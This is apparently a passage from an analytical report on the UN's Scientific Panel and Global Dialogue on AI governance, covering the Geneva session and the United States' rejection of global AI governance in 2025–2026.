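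The report was also rushed. The members produced it in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online, and left wider consultation with outside experts for later. The resolution does not specify how others should review a draft. Oweke attributes the resolution's vagueness to governments that could not agree on detailed principles. The IPCC process is slow partly because so many scientists check the text, and the Panel has not yet shown that it can get a comparable check within a year.

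The Panel is also not fully independent of the UN. According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN's digital office to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on several agencies. The Panel's report nevertheless lists that office as coordinator, under Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, although other agencies also supplied staff. Those who helped with drafting answered to the Panel on content. In the report, the Panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and says it could not have done its work without their contributions. With so few donors, the Panel is vulnerable if one withdraws.

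### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum where all 193 member states sat at the same table. All of them could attend, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports 163 national delegations among more than 3,000 participants, which is still far more countries than the AI summits had brought together.

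Guterres opened the first Global Dialogue on AI governance by naming safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Organisers had hoped for "tangible outcomes", in the words of Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The main result was the co-chairs' summary.

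The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces a list of four areas of "emerging convergence". They are that AI has great promise as well as risks; that unequal access to computing power, data and skills holds many countries back; that human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Few governments would dispute any of this in public, and none of the four points includes a deadline, a sum of money or a promise by a named country.

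Individual speakers at the Dialogue called for a global governance system, but the governments in Geneva did not negotiate or adopt a common text. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) overstated the result by reporting that the Dialogue had "called for" one.

### After Guterres

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, before the two bodies face their main tests. The second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027, and the Panel's next annual report is due in time for it, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) shows that in November new co-chairs were already planning the meeting. They will also have to seek the "common understandings" that replaced the idea of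 a resolution.

Those understandings will inform a high-level review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The first draft provided for a review every two years, but governments agreed to a single one. At the review, they may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue under their present terms. The resolution sets no expiry date for either body, so neither would close automatically if governments failed to agree.

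The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, which had not agreed on a successor to Guterres by 4 December (ABC News, *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026). The UN Charter has no rule for what happens if the Council fails to choose (Massoud, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*, 2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth informal poll on 30 November with 11 votes in favour and 4 against (Enikos, *ΟΗΕ*, 2026), but a veto could still stop her.

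Grynspan became head of the UN's trade and development body in 2021. When it published a report on AI in April 2025, she called for international cooperation to create a global AI framework. Her call is close to Guterres's position, but it does not commit her to his fund or to an agency.

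## Why did the United States reject the plan?

The Trump administration opposes any global governance of AI and treated the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue as steps towards it. Its officials argued that AI lies outside the UN's mandate, that China and other rivals could gain influence through UN bodies, and that focusing too much on risk would slow innovation. This was a reversal from 2024, when the United States led some of the UN's work on AI.

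### The American record in 2024

The United States drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, 78/265. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then the US ambassador to the UN, said it aimed to build "international consensus on a shared approach" to designing and using AI, according to an Associated Press caption in the Dumas Clarion (2024). The resolution called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, covered only non-military uses and was not binding. About 120 countries co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. By adopting it, governments acknowledged that the UN system had a distinctive role in reaching a global consensus on AI.

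On 1 July the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese draft on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The United States supported it, and it also passed without a vote. In September the Biden administration joined the consensus on the Global Digital Compact, which already contained the Panel and the Dialogue. In December, when the United States held the Security Council presidency, Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a meeting on AI. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, Kariuki, thanked the Americans for their leadership in governing the technology.

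The Biden administration never endorsed an agency, and everything it accepted at the UN was voluntary. In Donald Trump's first term, the United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles and helped found the Global Partnership on AI, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* points out. The later break was therefore not simply a return to his earlier policy.

The second Trump administration changed course within weeks. In February 2025 it declined to sign the non-binding declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Its AI Action Plan, published in July, accused many international efforts of promoting "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values. It also aimed to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

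Even so, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which created the two bodies, without a vote that August. Any delegation can ask for a recorded vote, so the United States could have requested one and voted against them, but it did not. This is weak evidence of consent, because a government can let a text through without liking it.

### The clash of September 2025

On 24 September Guterres presented the Panel and the Dialogue to the Security Council as "practical tools" that would give every country a say in AI governance and reduce fragmentation. He also listed four priorities. Mishra's *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* summarises them as human control over the use of force, coherent global regulatory frameworks, reliable information and a smaller gap in AI capacity between rich and poor countries.

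Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control in global governance ...". This wording appears in both the UN transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), and the UN press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. CSIS instead quotes him as saying "and global governance", which would be a much broader rejection. Kratsios removed the ambiguity five months later in New Delhi, when he rejected global governance outright.

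He said AI would do the most good if it spread widely, and that this depended on free citizens, prudent statesmen and independent nations rather than "bureaucratic management". He argued that broad overregulation encourages centralization, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He also dismissed social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" as ideological fixations.

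Kratsios accepted that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence, destabilise relations between states and reinforce political control. His remedy was American law, American commercial standards and a new export programme, through which allies could build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on secure American technology.

The argument about tyranny deserves more attention than it got. If one institution could license or forbid AI systems everywhere, whoever took control of it would have enormous power. That is a serious objection to an agency with that power, but it barely applies to a panel that summarises research.

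CSIS found that only the United States pushed back. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, welcomed the Panel and the Dialogue and wanted the UN to play a central role. He also attacked "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls. Russia still thought the Council was the wrong place to discuss AI in general, but it also welcomed both bodies, provided they respected state sovereignty.

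France wanted both bodies to start work quickly and warned that competing sets of rules would deepen digital divides. Denmark supported a "cohesive global framework". Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, praised his country's AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report but mentioned neither UN body.

Developing countries often wanted more than the Assembly had agreed to. Panama called for an international regulatory framework and independent auditing of AI systems. Sierra Leone wanted a global framework to limit the power that a few countries and companies hold over everyone else. Somalia warned of "digital colonialism". Like Kratsios, these governments cared about sovereignty, but they feared losing it to foreign technology companies rather than to the UN.

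The UN launched the Dialogue the next day without the United States. Guterres said it would complement the work of the OECD, the G7 and regional bodies. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, wanted it to address disparities in infrastructure and skills. The American companies Microsoft and Meta took part, and Meta encouraged other countries to follow the US government's action plan.

### The vote of 117 to 2

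On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly only had to appoint the Panel's 40 members, but the United States requested a recorded vote and used it to object to the Panel's existence. The vote was 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay also voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

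American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one member, the Russian AI expert Andrei Neznamov, saying he had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, she also said the United States would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection of members had not been transparent.

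Uruguay replied for the Group of 77 and China. In its full statement, the Group of 77 (2026) endorsed Guterres's list, recognised his efforts to find experts from every region, and regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter". It argued that developing countries needed impartial scientific advice to manage risks and design their own policies. It also wanted international frameworks for AI that upheld national sovereignty.

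The claim of overreach is weak. Article 13 of the UN Charter has the General Assembly initiate studies and make recommendations to promote cooperation in economic, social, health and other fields, which covers a panel that reviews research. Lovelace's list of core missions also left out development, on which the Group of 77 based its case. If AI were outside the UN's competence, the American resolution of 2024 would have been an overreach too.

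Her complaint about transparency is stronger. Guterres disclosed how many people applied and which UN bodies reviewed them, but that does not explain why one candidate was preferred to another. Britain, which supported the Panel, asked its members to publish how they would write reports and handle disagreements.

### How the American position developed in 2026

Eight days after the vote, Kratsios told the AI summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He singled out the Global Dialogue for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear", according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance*. The Dialogue's first full session was still five months away. He also argued that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He proposed "real AI sovereignty" instead, which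 New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) describes as a model built on American technology.

In practice, the rejection was partial. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues, and said talks with allies about national security threats were continuing (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)). The United States also sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to the Dialogue's July session in Geneva, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty, Brookings reported.

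The administration put more effort into groups it could lead. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths, had 24 signatories by the end of June. At its summit that month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Earlier that day, Guterres had asked the countries leading in AI to share information about emerging safety risks. Kratsios returned to the Security Council on 23 September and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That same week, the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly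 to the Security Council* (2026) noted a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. The administration was willing to discuss AI dangers with its main rival if the two governments did so directly.

The latest dispute concerned a Russian draft resolution on the UN's role in governing non-military AI. In late November the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian state agency Sputnik reported 42 abstentions. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

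This time the European Union, Britain, Canada and Japan joined the United States in opposing the draft, though mostly because of how Russia had handled it. The EU said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed it. The full Assembly is due to consider the text in December.

### Was it "centralized control"?

The charge that the UN would control AI is wrong as a description of what governments agreed. A body that controlled AI would need the power to give orders, withhold permission or punish those who refuse, and neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has any of these powers. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised Kratsios for telling the UN that it would not dictate American policy, but nothing in Resolution 79/325 would have let the UN do so.

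Although the Panel's findings are non-binding, a government might base a new AI law on them, and American companies would have to obey that law to do business there. But this would be a sovereign state regulating its own market, which is hard to reconcile with a complaint about centralization. It could also happen without a UN panel, since governments already copy one another's laws.

Kratsios, however, spoke of "efforts" to assert control. Read as a warning about where the UN's work was heading, his charge is much stronger.

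Guterres supplied most of the evidence for it. In 2023 he had favoured an agency, and his Advisory Body left room for one with enforcement powers later. Outsiders also noticed the UN moving in this direction. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025), an Arms Control Association article, described the UN as considering "possible curbs" on AI's future use. A harsher commentary in the Washington Examiner accused the UN of having long tried to "preempt" AI governance, at times with the Biden administration's help.

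On 24 November 2026, Guterres told the Security Council that governments must use the Panel and the Dialogue "to build effective cooperation". He said this meant common baselines for the most advanced AI systems, common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, and a multilateral framework for managing those risks, "backed by credible and independent oversight". He also wanted AI companies held to account as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology are. In Xinhua's account, he named no institution to provide the oversight and proposed no penalties. But an American official could fairly say that Guterres saw the two voluntary bodies as a route to something stronger.

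The speech came 14 months after Kratsios first objected, so it cannot explain the rejection, though it makes his suspicion look reasonable. But Guterres could not get what he wanted on his own. Only governments could create an oversight body, and the United States could refuse to join a treaty or veto binding measures in the Security Council. Governments also mostly weakened the proposals as they negotiated from 2024 to 2025.

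Supporting the Panel did not oblige a country to support later proposals. Many of the countries that voted for the Panel's members in February opposed Russia's draft in November, and the United States could have done the same.

### Rivals and innovation

The worry about rivals has some basis. CSIS argues that China's leaders see UN governance as a chance to weaken American leadership in AI and win goodwill among developing countries. Russia's success in the Second Committee also shows that the United States and its closest allies can lose a vote on AI when every country counts equally.

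But the vote the United States lost was on a non-binding text. China has no more members on the Panel than the United States, and none of them represents a government. The Americans' absence also leaves China with less competition. CSIS described a "leadership vacuum" that China appeared ready to fill. China is meanwhile building a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a planned headquarters in Shanghai, and Brookings reports that 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish it. A weaker UN would not stop that project and might help it. The best argument for taking part is that in 2024 the United States wrote the first resolution and every other government accepted it.

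The objection about innovation is harder to judge because it depends on rules that nobody has written. Trump told the Assembly that he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution", and that the United States was far ahead of China and intended to stay there. Strict international rules could delay American companies and raise their costs. A research summary and an annual meeting do neither, and they could reduce delays and costs if they helped governments make their national rules more compatible, which is one of the Compact's aims.

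Some AI companies want more international coordination. The day after Trump's speech, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Security Council for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and for fast reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed systems for evaluation and verification, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Both companies had released new models within the previous week (ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026)), so they evidently did not think coordination required them to stop releasing models.

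Large companies can afford compliance costs that would put a smaller competitor out of business, so Kratsios had a point when he argued in New Delhi that rules protect incumbents. He was less convincing when he spoke for developing countries. In the consultations before the Geneva session, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. This partly supports his view that poorer countries want access to AI more than warnings about it, but the Group of 77 had asked for both and wanted them to come through the UN.
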